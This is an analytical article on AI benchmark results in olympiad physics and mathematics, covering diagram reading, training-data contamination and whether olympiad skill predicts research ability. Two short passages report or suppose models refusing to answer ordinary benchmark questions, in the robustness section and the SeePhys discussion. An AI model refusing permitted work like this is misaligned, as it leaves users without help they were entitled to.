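Xu and colleagues reached a very different result with PhysElite, a set of 11,586 problems from the textbooks, handouts and old competition papers that 15 prize-winning students in China used for training. The team tested 18 models in English and Chinese. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the official one. Three LLM judges also scored the steps of each solution. The table shows some of the results.

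| Solver | Correct answers | Score for steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 33.7% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 49.6% |
| o3-mini, without images | 26.2% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.8% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 25.0% |
| Prize-winning students | 48.5% | 65.2% |

Partial credit explains some of the gap with the IPhO scores. GPT-4o earned 35% of the available points on the 2025 IPhO in HiPhO's marking. On PhysElite it got 10.4% for answers but 25% for steps. HiPhO and PhysElite score steps differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that partial credit accounts for more than half of the difference for this model.

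The models were also considerably weaker than the best models of late 2026. Xu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 without its extended reasoning mode, and tested none of its successors. No model had a scaffold to check its work, although Huang's results show how much that can help with long solutions.

The difficulty of the physics doesn't easily explain some of the results. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro without seeing any of the diagrams. Four models scored over ten points higher on the hard problems than on the medium ones, whereas students did worse as the problems got harder. Xu and colleagues think this is because developers train models on hard competition problems rather than everyday practice material. That is possible, but a similar pattern would appear if many of the practice problems were faulty or ambiguous.

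Written hints about the solution also had puzzlingly little effect, changing none of six models' answer scores by more than half a point. If the models mostly failed because they chose the wrong physics, as the analysis of Claude's errors suggests, a useful hint should have changed the scores more. Perhaps the hints were too vague, or the models failed for reasons a hint couldn't fix. For example, about two thirds of the problems ask for a formula, and a model may have given it in an unexpected form. The researchers did compare the judges' marks with those of human experts on 800 responses, so poor marking is unlikely to explain everything.

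The reported totals also don't quite match the scores by field. Weighting Claude's scores in the five fields by the number of problems in each gives about 25.5% rather than the reported 28.1%, and the same calculation for Grok gives 31.6% rather than 33.7%. These differences are too small to change the overall conclusion, but they are another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

Correct answers often came with flawed working. Xu and colleagues report that Grok completed only 21.8% of the problems without an error in any step, which would mean that more than a third of its correct answers had at least one step that the judges marked down.

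The students' score of 48.5% isn't a fair target for the models. It draws on the usual training records of 15 prize-winning students, and the problems came from such students' training materials. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with the style of the problems may have affected the result.

PhysElite is therefore good evidence that these models, answering in one go, made many mistakes on a wide range of practice problems, but weak evidence about what the best systems can do now. Someone could settle much of the doubt by running a current model on a few hundred problems from the set and having a physicist check every answer that differs from the official one.

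### The missing experimental exam

All the IPhO scores above leave out the experimental exam, which is worth 40% of a student's possible total.

The experimental exam tests partly different skills. Chandler reports that at the 2025 IPhO, the student with the best theory score came second overall and the student with the best experimental score came eighth. The winner, Hyeokjoon Lee of South Korea, scored 43.2 points. HiPhO gives the top theory score as 29.2, so the runner-up scored at most 14 of the 20 points on the experiment. A model with 30 points in theory would have needed 13.2 on the experiment to tie with Lee.

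Students in the experimental exam have to set up unfamiliar equipment, decide what to measure and how often, notice when a reading looks wrong, and estimate the uncertainty in their results. A theory problem can describe an experiment, but the setter has already made most of these decisions.

The closest result to a test of experimental skill in Huang's survey comes from the data analysis exam of the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics. Language models scored 88.5% on the 2025 exam, slightly more than their 85.6% on the theory exam. This suggests that they can analyze measurements well once someone has made them. The exam doesn't test whether a model could collect good data, for example by telling an experimenter what to do next.

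## How much do diagrams hold models back?

The three theory problems of the 2025 IPhO have about five figures each, yet a model that couldn't see them did as well as one that could. According to Huang, P1, an open model that reads only text, scored 21.2 out of 30, and P1-VL, a related model with vision, scored 21.0. Huang suspects that the figures were too hard for P1-VL and that it lost marks by misreading them. But the figures may also have mattered less than one would expect from how many there are.

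### What an image can add to a problem

Suppose a problem asks for the acceleration of a block sliding without friction down a 30° slope. The answer is g sin 30°. A photograph of a ski slope would only decorate the problem, and a sketch of the block with the angle marked would repeat the text. But if the examiner deletes "30°" from the text and leaves it in the sketch, the solver needs the sketch to find the angle.

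Only this last version tests vision, because a model that ignored the image could still solve the other two. More than half of the items in OlympiadBench have an image, but we can't tell from that how many of them test vision. Even the last version is an imperfect test, because textbooks use 30° so often that a model might guess it.

To isolate the effect of vision, researchers give a model the same problem with the image, with a written caption instead, and with neither. The score with neither shows how often the model can guess or recall the answer. If the model solves the problem only with an accurate caption, it probably has trouble reading the image rather than doing the physics.

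### Taking the diagram away

*SeePhys* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this design on 2,000 physics questions, which range from middle school to PhD qualifying exams and include olympiad problems. Physicists judged the image essential for 75% of the questions. For the other 25%, the text contained all the key information. The team added a fourth condition that presented the whole question, including its text, as a single image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

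| Model | Role of image | With image | With caption | Text only | All in one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Essential | 49.0 | 40.3 | 32.0 | 21.0 |
| o4-mini | Essential | 46.5 | 40.5 | 29.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Essential | 27.9 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | Essential | 17.1 | 15.9 | 10.1 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Optional | 72.4 | 64.4 | 68.6 | 39.6 |
| o4-mini | Optional | 68.4 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 58.4 |
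| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Optional | 53.8 | 47.6 | 23.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o | Optional | 36.4 | 40.0 | 35.4 | 24.0 |

When the image was removed, o4-mini's score fell by 16.6 points on the questions where the image was essential and by only 1.7 on the others. The large drop on the essential questions is a good sign that the model was using the images, since the score of a model that couldn't use them wouldn't fall.

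More surprisingly, o4-mini still answered 29.9% of the questions with essential images correctly when the image was removed, nearly two thirds of the 46.5% it scored with the image. It can't have picked from a list of options, because the team had made all the multiple-choice questions open-ended. It may have assumed a standard setup, as with the 30° slope, or remembered the problem. The physicists may also have called some images essential when a solver could do without them. Whatever the reason, the 46.5% overstates how often the model got the answer by reading the diagram.

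The captions recovered about two thirds of o4-mini's loss and half of Gemini's. But o4-mini wrote the captions, so they could leave out or misstate whatever it failed to see. Captions written by a physicist would better separate errors in reading the diagrams from errors in reasoning.

Whether a caption works better than the image also depends on the subject. *Multimodal Reasoning for Science* (2025) describes the system that won a 2025 competition based on SeePhys. The system used the image for circuits, electromagnetic fields, projectile motion and some other topics, because the image had worked better for these in trials on questions with published answers. It used a caption for the rest.

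Gemini's results in the last column are the strangest, because it did worse with the whole question in one image than with no diagram at all. It must have had trouble reading the words, and Xiang and colleagues also attribute the result to poor text recognition. A low score in this condition is therefore weak evidence that a model understands diagrams poorly.

Claude's score of 23.6% on the optional questions without images is also hard to explain, since the text was supposed to be enough to answer them. Perhaps Claude often declined to answer when a question mentioned a missing figure.

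### Moving the same facts into the picture

Taking away an essential image also takes away information, so even a solver with perfect eyesight would do worse. A successor with the same lead author avoids this. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, wrote four versions of each of 1,000 physics problems, with the same facts and the same answer in all four:

- In the first, everything is in words.
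- In the second, a diagram shows the layout, such as how a circuit is wired, while the values stay in the text.
- In the third, the values and labels are in the diagram too.
- In the fourth, the whole problem is one image, with the question in handwriting.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The average is for all 15 models the team tested. Results marked with an asterisk come from a subset of 200 problems, and the others come from the remaining 800.

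| Solver | All in words | Layout in image | Layout and values in image | All in image | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7* | 74.0 | 67.0 | 56.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro* | 71.0 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 53.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5 | 41.8 | 32.9 | 23.8 | 23.2 | 8.9 |
| Average of models | 49.2 | 46.1 | 38.7 | 35.8 | 21.4 |
| High school students* | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 56.0 | 49.0 |

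The models' scores fell by an average of 13.4 points between the first version and the last. More than half of that drop came when the values moved into the diagram, where a model has to read a label such as "12 V" and also work out which battery it belongs to. The layout alone accounted for only 3 points, although one small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, distorts this average because it scored 17.5 points higher with the diagram than without. Excluding that model, the layout accounted for 4.5 points, still less than the values.

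The 100 Chinese students who took the test did slightly better with diagrams than without. This is good evidence that the drawings were clear and that the models had difficulty with them because of their own limitations.

Some of the differences between versions are due to chance, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 142 of the 200 problems in words and 133 as images. The published percentages imply that, as images, it failed 32 of the problems it had solved in words and solved 23 that it had failed in words. A net loss of nine could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 63 problems and gained only eight, which chance can't explain. In the spring of 2026, diagrams were a serious handicap for some leading models and perhaps a minor one for others.

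Xiang and colleagues also found that a model can get better at problems with diagrams without getting better at reading the diagrams. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by reinforcement learning on physics problems that can't be solved without their images, then repeated the training with every image blacked out. They tested both versions with normal images.

| Training | All in words | All in image |
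|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| With images | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| With black images | 20.9% | 13.0% |

The model trained on black images improved at least as much as the other. It must have learned from the text, which still contained formulas, common question types and hints about the likely answers. When the researchers also deleted all the training text, the gains nearly disappeared. Neither kind of training narrowed the gap between words and images. If a developer reports a higher score on diagram problems, the model may have become better at physics without getting better at reading diagrams.

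### Problems to solve in the picture

In principle, words could replace the diagram in all these physics problems without losing any information. That isn't true of some problems in the Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest that *M3Kang* calls the world's largest in mathematics, with more than six million participants a year.

Dekoninck and colleagues took 168 problems for six age groups from the Albanian version of the 2025 Kangaroo and translated them into English. They gave each problem to the models as a single image containing the text, the figures and the five answer options. GPT-5.5 got 94.9% right, GPT-5.4 92.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 72.3%.

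GPT-5.5's Kangaroo score is close to its 97% on the 2026 AIME, but the Kangaroo is much easier for people, since it is mainly for middle school and early high school students. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect on the same AIME but could solve only about 65% of the Kangaroo problems, assuming it guessed at random on the rest.

Dekoninck and colleagues found that models often fail when they have to reason in "image space" instead of first turning the picture into words. They suggest that models trained mostly on text may put it into words even when a person would solve the problem by looking at the picture.

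Describing the picture in words works well for some spatial problems. Suppose you fold a square sheet of paper, 4 cm wide, in half from left to right and again from bottom to top, then punch a hole through all the layers at (3, 3.5), measured in centimetres from the sheet's original bottom-left corner. You can find the other holes without imagining the folding, because each fold reflects the hole across the middle of the sheet. The unfolded paper has holes at (3, 3.5), (1, 3.5), (3, 0.5) and (1, 0.5).

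Replacing a diagram with a description works badly when the problem is to decide which of five torn scraps fits a gap in a page. A person can compare the edges by eye, but a model that works from a description needs one that records every bump. If two scraps differ only in a bump that the description leaves out, the model cannot tell them apart by reasoning.

This explanation is plausible, but the Kangaroo scores don't test it directly. The models weren't given a version with the text typed out, so some errors may come from misread words or ordinary mathematical mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues also don't give students' scores on the same 168 problems.

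### Easy pictures that models still get wrong

More recent models have the same weakness on much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors by cause, and a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

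The 73% looks less extreme given that 58% of the questions had images. It implies that models gave wrong answers at least twice as often on questions with images as on those without. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed, so the set doesn't fairly represent easy tasks.

People, who were tested on a larger set of candidate questions, did best on vision, with 84% correct, and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, with 76%. The models had the opposite pattern on the final questions, with 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests models on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses.

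Longer reasoning did little to improve vision. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and counted a set as passed only if the model answered all four correctly on each of four tries. The table shows how many sets Gemini 4 Carbon passed at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Type of question | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and rule-following | 55.1% | 97.5% |
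| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

This measure is demanding, because a model with an independent 98% chance of success on each of the 16 tries would pass only 72% of the sets. Small differences in accuracy therefore look large. But the measure is the same for both types of question, and extra reasoning added 42.4 points for one type and 3.1 for the other. A likely explanation is that a model can find an arithmetic slip by rechecking its working, but if it has seen five mugs where there are six, nothing in its working will reveal the error.

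The weakness is shrinking in the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.2% of the vision sets and 98.3% of the mathematical ones. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 62.4% and 83.3%.

### Measuring the image with code

Olympiad problems often require a model to measure something in a figure as well as recognize what the figure shows. For example, in the 2025 IPhO problem about the mass of a galaxy's central bulge, reading a speed of 70 km/s from the curve instead of 62 km/s makes the mass 27% too high, just over the 25% error that the marking scheme allows.

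A short program can do better by counting pixels. Suppose the mark for 0 km/s is in pixel row 900 of the image, the mark for 100 km/s is in row 100, and the curve at the chosen distance is in row 404. The speed is then

v = 100 × (900 − 404)/(900 − 100) = 62 km/s.

An error of one pixel changes the speed by only 0.125 km/s and the mass by about 0.4%.

Huang's agent, which got full marks on the theory exam, measures figures in a separate step. Gemini 3.1 Pro first solves a sub-question without running any code, and is then prompted to identify any measurements the solution relies on. It takes these measurements, usually with a Python program, in a separate conversation where it sees only the figure and a description of the quantities. It then rewrites the solution with the new values. Huang doesn't say how far off the model's readings by eye were or how many marks the agent would have lost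 by using them.

A model can sometimes read a diagram more accurately by eye than with code. When a data point lies exactly on a grid line, the model can read the intended value by eye, while a program may introduce an error of about 1%. The model therefore chooses between the two methods. Occasionally the program also measures the wrong object, and the result is far from the true value.

The agent takes the median of three measurements, which makes measuring the wrong object less likely to matter. If each measurement has an independent 10% chance of using the wrong object, the chance that at least two do is 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But the errors may not be independent. If another curve in the figure has a similar colour, the program could follow the wrong one all three times.

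Huang compares the code to a ruler, which a person also needs to measure accurately. On that view, the agent earned its marks fairly. But the model still has to find the right curve and understand the axes before the code can make a precise reading. The code therefore compensates for the model's poor judgement of distance, but not for any difficulty in recognising what the figure shows.

Huang also made the figures easier for Gemini to see by cropping out empty background and splitting two-panel figures into separate images. This helps because Gemini represents every image with a fixed number of tokens, however much of it is blank. These steps leave the content unchanged, but a person decided where to crop and split.

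Measuring pixels would help less with the step that lowered models' performance most in *SeePhys Pro*, which was matching each value to the right part of the diagram. The position of "12 V" on the page doesn't determine which of two nearby batteries it describes. Code seems better suited to counting, and Kelly and colleagues gave their models no tools, so a program might have prevented some of the miscounts. But 16% of the failures they examined involved partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, and a program that looks for separate outlines could miscount those too.

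## Do the scores reflect reasoning or remembered problems?

Many olympiad problems were online, with solutions, years before the models that now solve them were trained. A model trained on a problem may recall the answer, or the key idea in its solution, instead of working it out. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check whether it included a given problem. Researchers mostly look for signs of contamination in the scores instead.

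### How a test problem gets into the training data

The simplest kind of contamination is an exact copy of a test question in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which its developers make public. One part of the data contained at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the developers also used to evaluate the model. The developers have since fixed the mistake, which their filters had missed.

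Such filters usually look for matching text, such as a run of 13 words that also occurs in the test. A Vietnamese translation of an IMO problem shares no such run with the English version, though the mathematics is the same. Paraphrases cause the same difficulty. Spiesberger and colleagues found reworded equivalents in Olmo's data for every problem in one programming benchmark and for 76% of the problems in another. None of the several published filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

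A forum thread can reveal a problem's solution without quoting the problem, as when someone asks for a hint on "the stick problem from this year's IMO" and the replies contain the formula. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, add that a model trained on another model's output may pick up test questions in altered form. A new contest problem may also resemble an older one without anyone noticing.

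Developers can also contaminate a score without any leak. Suppose they train ten versions of a model and release the one that did best on the 2024 AIME. Its score on that exam will probably be too high, even if none of the versions was trained on the questions. Balunovic and colleagues count this as contamination too.

Olympiad problems are especially likely to be in a model's training data. The IMO's website has every paper back to 1959, with the recent ones in dozens of languages, and enthusiasts post several solutions to a problem on forums such as AoPS. Coaches also reuse old problems as exercises, which creates more copies. Some archives are less exposed. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, say that most older Putnam problems come from books available only as scans, which a program collecting web text would not have read properly.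 That can't be true of recent Putnam problems, since Kedlaya posts the papers and solutions as ordinary files.

### Exams from before and after a model's release

If a model has memorised an old exam, it should do better on that exam than on a new one of the same difficulty. But exams vary in difficulty, so Balunovic and colleagues used students' results to account for this when they compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

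Suppose a score of 60% beat 95% of students in 2025, while 65% beat the same share in 2024. A model that scored 60% on the 2025 exam should then score about 65% on the 2024 exam. If it scores 78%, the extra 13 points need another explanation.

Most models beat this method's predictions for the 2024 AIME by 10% to 20%. The largest gap was for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, which beat its predicted score by nearly 60%. That figure is probably relative to the predicted score, not in percentage points, because the model solved only a third of the 2025 problems, and another 60 points would have put it close to full marks in 2024.

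The method assumes, not quite correctly, that whatever makes an exam easier for students makes it easier for models to the same extent. The models in the study averaged 64.5% on algebra and only 48.8% on combinatorics, so an exam with more algebra could raise their scores without any contamination. But Balunovic and colleagues made the same comparison for the HMMT, a less famous contest, and found a much smaller gap. A general flaw in the method would probably have affected both contests. The AIME's fame is a more plausible explanation, because more copies of it are online and more developers use it to choose between versions of a model.

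The scores were inflated, but only to a limited extent. Reasoning models still did well on the new contests, and Balunovic and colleagues concluded that performance on older contests generalised well to newer ones.

By 2026 the gap had largely disappeared from MathArena's own tests. Dekoninck and colleagues write that scores on editions from before and after a model's release are "almost always very consistent". They rebuild these benchmarks regularly, now from research papers, and retire old editions quickly, so the questions have little time to spread. This is good evidence that regular renewal works, but weaker evidence about scores on old exams.

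### Changing the problem

Researchers can also alter an old problem so that a remembered solution no longer fits. It matters a great deal what they alter.

If two opposite corners are removed from an 8 × 8 chessboard, 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares can't cover the 62 squares that are left. The famous proof is that opposite corners have the same colour, so 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other remain, but every domino covers one of each. The same argument works on a 10 × 10 board, where 48 squares of one colour and 50 of the other remain.

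Suppose the two corners removed from the 8 × 8 board are instead on the same side. They have different colours, so 31 squares of each colour remain and counting colours no longer rules out a tiling. Dominoes can cover this board. The row with the missing corners has six squares left, which take three dominoes, and each of the other seven rows takes four. A solver who remembers only that missing corners make the task impossible will get this wrong, although the question has barely changed.

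In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of change to 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The original method still worked on the simple version of each problem. To create the hard version, they changed as few words as possible while ensuring that the original method failed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
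|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B is a clear case of memorisation. Its developers built its training data partly from MATH's official training problems. It solved 32.3% of the originals that came from that set but 5.2% of those that came from the test set, and its score fell sharply when only the numbers changed. The three reasoning models at the top of the table did almost as well on the simple versions as on the originals, so they can't have relied much on memorised answers.

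Their losses on the hard versions are more difficult to interpret because those versions require harder mathematics, so Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's wrong solutions. They attributed 40% of the errors to memory, such as using the old method without checking whether it still applied. The share was 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the 20 solutions were typical, memory accounts for roughly 9 of the 16 points o1-mini lost.

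In one of the problems, three of ten people sitting at a round table are chosen at random, and the probability that they were sitting next to one another is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give talks in a random order, and the second speaker must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The second speaker can be any of the ten people and the two neighbours can speak in either order, so 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders work, and the answer is 1/36. Claude got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. The other seven had different causes, so most of the failures were ordinary mistakes even though the example was chosen to show memorisation.

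Later work supports a cautious reading. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) compared the problem-solving moves in models' solutions to the 115 problems from MATH's test set. Compared with their solutions to the original problems, the models' solutions changed more on the hard versions than on the simple ones, even in the opening steps. The models had changed their approach at least somewhat and still got more answers wrong. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 94% on the simple versions and 84% on the hard ones. On the same problems, o1-mini had scored 97% and 77%.

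### Altered Putnam problems

MATH is easier than an olympiad, but two groups have altered Putnam problems. For *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that produce new versions of 100 of them. o1-preview scored 51% on the originals and 43% on the new versions. GPT-4o fell from 30% to 22%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 28% to 27%. The paper's summary gives a drop of 19.6 points for o1-preview, which doesn't match its table of paired results.

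In 63 of the 100 problems, the programs changed only the wording and variable names, so the answer stayed the same. A model that recognised a reworded problem could still have recalled its answer. The drop may therefore understate how much the models remembered.

Gulati and colleagues also deliberately trained a model on the original problems to see how memorisation would affect its scores. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the new versions. The gap after training was 47 points, compared with 8 for o1-preview, so o1-preview may have remembered some problems but wasn't simply reciting solutions.

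Hao and colleagues rewrote all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024 and tested 18 models. Renaming the variables lowered scores relatively little. Moving a problem to a new setting while keeping the plan of the proof lowered them more, with o3 falling from 51.5% to 38.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5%. Hao and colleagues conclude that even strong models have trouble carrying a plan over to a changed setting.

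Their own example suggests another cause. The original problem is about the best shape for a buoy made of two cones joined to a cylinder, and the ratio of height to radius comes out as a neat (2/5)√5. In the rewritten version, with one cone, the solver follows the same five steps but ends with

15x³ − 32x² + 96x − 128 = 0,

whose only positive root is about 1.552. Putnam setters choose numbers that work out nicely, and a rewriting program doesn't. Some of the lost marks may come from messier algebra, and from solvers who took an ugly result as a sign that they had gone wrong.

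Some changes to the problems barely test memory. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrites the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, some of which distort the syntax or encode the words visually. Most closed models coped, while two open ones lost about half their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. All the models handled substituted words fairly well, so the failures probably come from trouble reading the distorted text.

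### When reasoning hides the memory

A model that does equally well on old and altered problems may still have memorised the old ones. Lan and colleagues showed this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose developers had openly trained it on part of GSM8K. They reworded questions from that part and made other versions with new numbers. When the model could write out its reasoning, it scored 94.6% on the reworded questions and 96.2% on those with new numbers. When it had to answer at once, it scored 42.3% on the reworded questions, whose answers it had seen in training, and 33.2% on those with new numbers.

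By the same test, GPT-4o had probably seen questions from GSM8K and MATH, but GPT-5.1 showed no sign of having seen them. Lan and colleagues warn that they can't tell why the two models differ.

Although the model remembered the school arithmetic problems, this didn't inflate its ordinary score, because it could also solve them by reasoning. On problems too hard for the model to solve by reasoning, memory can determine whether it answers correctly, as it did in Gulati and colleagues' experiment.

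### Near-copies of new problems

A new exam can also contain old material. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report, to look for earlier versions of the problems on the 2025 AIME and HMMT. It found similar problems online for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Most were on question-and-answer sites such as Mathematics Stack Exchange and Quora.

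The first AIME question asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 must divide 56. It is also greater than 16, so it must be 28 or 56. That makes b either 21 or 49, and the answer is 70. A model that had seen the Quora page had most of the solution, but the trick is so standard that a well-prepared student would have used it without having seen the page.

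Eight of the exam's 30 questions had near-copies. OpenAI's o3-mini, released days before the exam, averaged 26 correct answers. Even if it got all eight right only because of the near-copies, it still solved 18 of the other 22, or 82%. GPT-4o averaged 3.5 correct answers, all of which could have been among the eight. Balunovic and colleagues judge that the near-copies, mostly of easier problems, didn't affect the overall results.

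A web search may miss a problem that uses the same idea in different words. Finding a page online also doesn't prove that a developer trained a model on it.

### What a fresh exam rules out

When a model earns full marks within days of a contest, as at the 2026 IMO, copies of the exam in its training data can't explain the score. Balunovic and colleagues point out that developers need much longer than that to add new data to a model. This argument doesn't cover models that came out later, such as the one that got a perfect score on the 2025 IPhO theory exam.

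Even when an exam is new, a model may have practiced heavily on similar problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school arithmetic problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need real reasoning to solve its next problem, while the second may need little more than "muscle memory", even though the problem is new to it.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a set of long written puzzles, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on the other half as well. In a more realistic test, reworded questions made up only four in every 10,000 training items, and accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy didn't improve on a related set of detective stories, but this is weak evidence because the model scored close to chance on them both before and after training.

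None of these studies included the same experiment with olympiad problems. Models that do well on the AIME also tend to do well on the HMMT and on Carnegie Mellon's contest, with rank correlations above 0.8, so they haven't just learned the patterns of one exam. But all three contests draw on the same topics and tricks, so the same training could have prepared a model for all of them.

Students also practice on variants of problems, and their medals still count. Lan and colleagues similarly argue that if such practice lets a model solve a question it has never seen, the model has learned how to solve that kind of problem, and its score reflects real ability. Their argument seems right if the claim is only that the model can solve olympiad problems.

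People usually take a student's medal as a sign of wider mathematical talent, which is reasonable partly because no student can practise on everything. A student who works through three hard problems a day for five years completes about 5,500. For Omni-MATH alone, Gao and colleagues collected nearly 30,000 items before filtering, and a developer can train a model on all of them and generate more. A model may therefore need less original thinking than a student to reach the same score, because more of the exam resembles problems it has practised.

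How much the scores reflect reasoning depends on how routine the problems are. The two gold-medal models of 2025 failed only the IMO problem that fairly standard methods couldn't solve, as we would expect if their scores came from heavy practice. The 2026 paper was less routine, so full marks on it are harder to explain by practice.

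## Does success at olympiads predict success at research?

OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, a page of research proofs that one of its models wrote in early 2026, presents the work as building on the company's gold-medal score on the 2025 IMO. On this view, olympiads and research draw on the same ability to reason at length, and research mostly needs more of it. This is consistent with Alexander Wei's estimates that top humans take ten minutes to solve an AIME problem and 100 minutes to solve an IMO problem. Two more tenfold increases give 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work, which is enough for some research results.

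First Proof tests AI systems on research problems. The mathematicians who run it write in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) that finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving the conjectures. Olympiad contestants don't have to find either. The setters have already chosen the question, checked that it has an answer, and made sure that a student can find it in an hour or two with school methods. A researcher can spend months on a conjecture that turns out to be false or not useful.

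One of First Proof's problems looks at first like an olympiad problem. It can be described as a vote among a company's shareholders, whose stakes add up to 1. Each shareholder votes yes with probability p, independently of the others. For which values of p is there at least a probability p that the yes voters' stakes total at least p, however the stakes are divided?

Most large values fail quickly. Take p = 0.4 and three shareholders with equal stakes. One yes vote is only a third of the company, so at least two must vote yes, and the probability of that is

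3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4. The same example rules out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. Two equal shareholders rule out every p between 1/2 and 1, because both must vote yes and p² is less than p. A good contestant could find all this in minutes.

Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3. They could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and even that required an unexpected link to a conjecture that mathematicians have only partly solved in almost 40 years. An olympiad couldn't include this question because nobody has a full solution.

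### The same models on two kinds of question

In *FrontierScience* (2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues at OpenAI tested the same models on an olympiad track and a research track. For the olympiad track, 42 former medallists and national coaches wrote new short-answer problems in physics, chemistry and biology. For the research track, 45 scientists wrote tasks that should take a PhD researcher at least three to five hours. In one task, the model has to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye affects the dye's structure, spectrum and reactivity. The public version has 100 olympiad problems and 60 research tasks.

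At launch, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad track and 25% on the research track. Gemini 3 Pro scored within a point of GPT-5.2 on the olympiad track, and the older GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the research track.

Much of the 52-point gap may come from the scoring, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks that olympiad ability doesn't carry over to research. GPT-5 marked each research answer out of ten points, and an answer counted as a success only if it earned at least seven. A model with an independent 55% chance of earning each point would average 5.5 points but reach seven only about 27% of the time. A 25% success rate is therefore compatible with earning more than half the points on average.

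The writers also discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's models handled well, so the scores depend partly on how strictly they did this in each track. Nobody has measured how human experts would do. Low scores also call for caution because experts who re-graded leading physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found broken evaluations and scores near saturation.

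Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its score from 67.5% to 77.1% on the olympiad problems and from 18% to 25% on the research tasks. This is some support for a shared ability, although o3 did slightly worse on research at high effort than at medium.

### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof comes closer to research mathematics. Its problems came from the work of mathematicians who had solved them but had not put the proofs online. Anyone could take part in the February 2026 trial, and it was hard to tell what the models had done without human help. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, and had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems.

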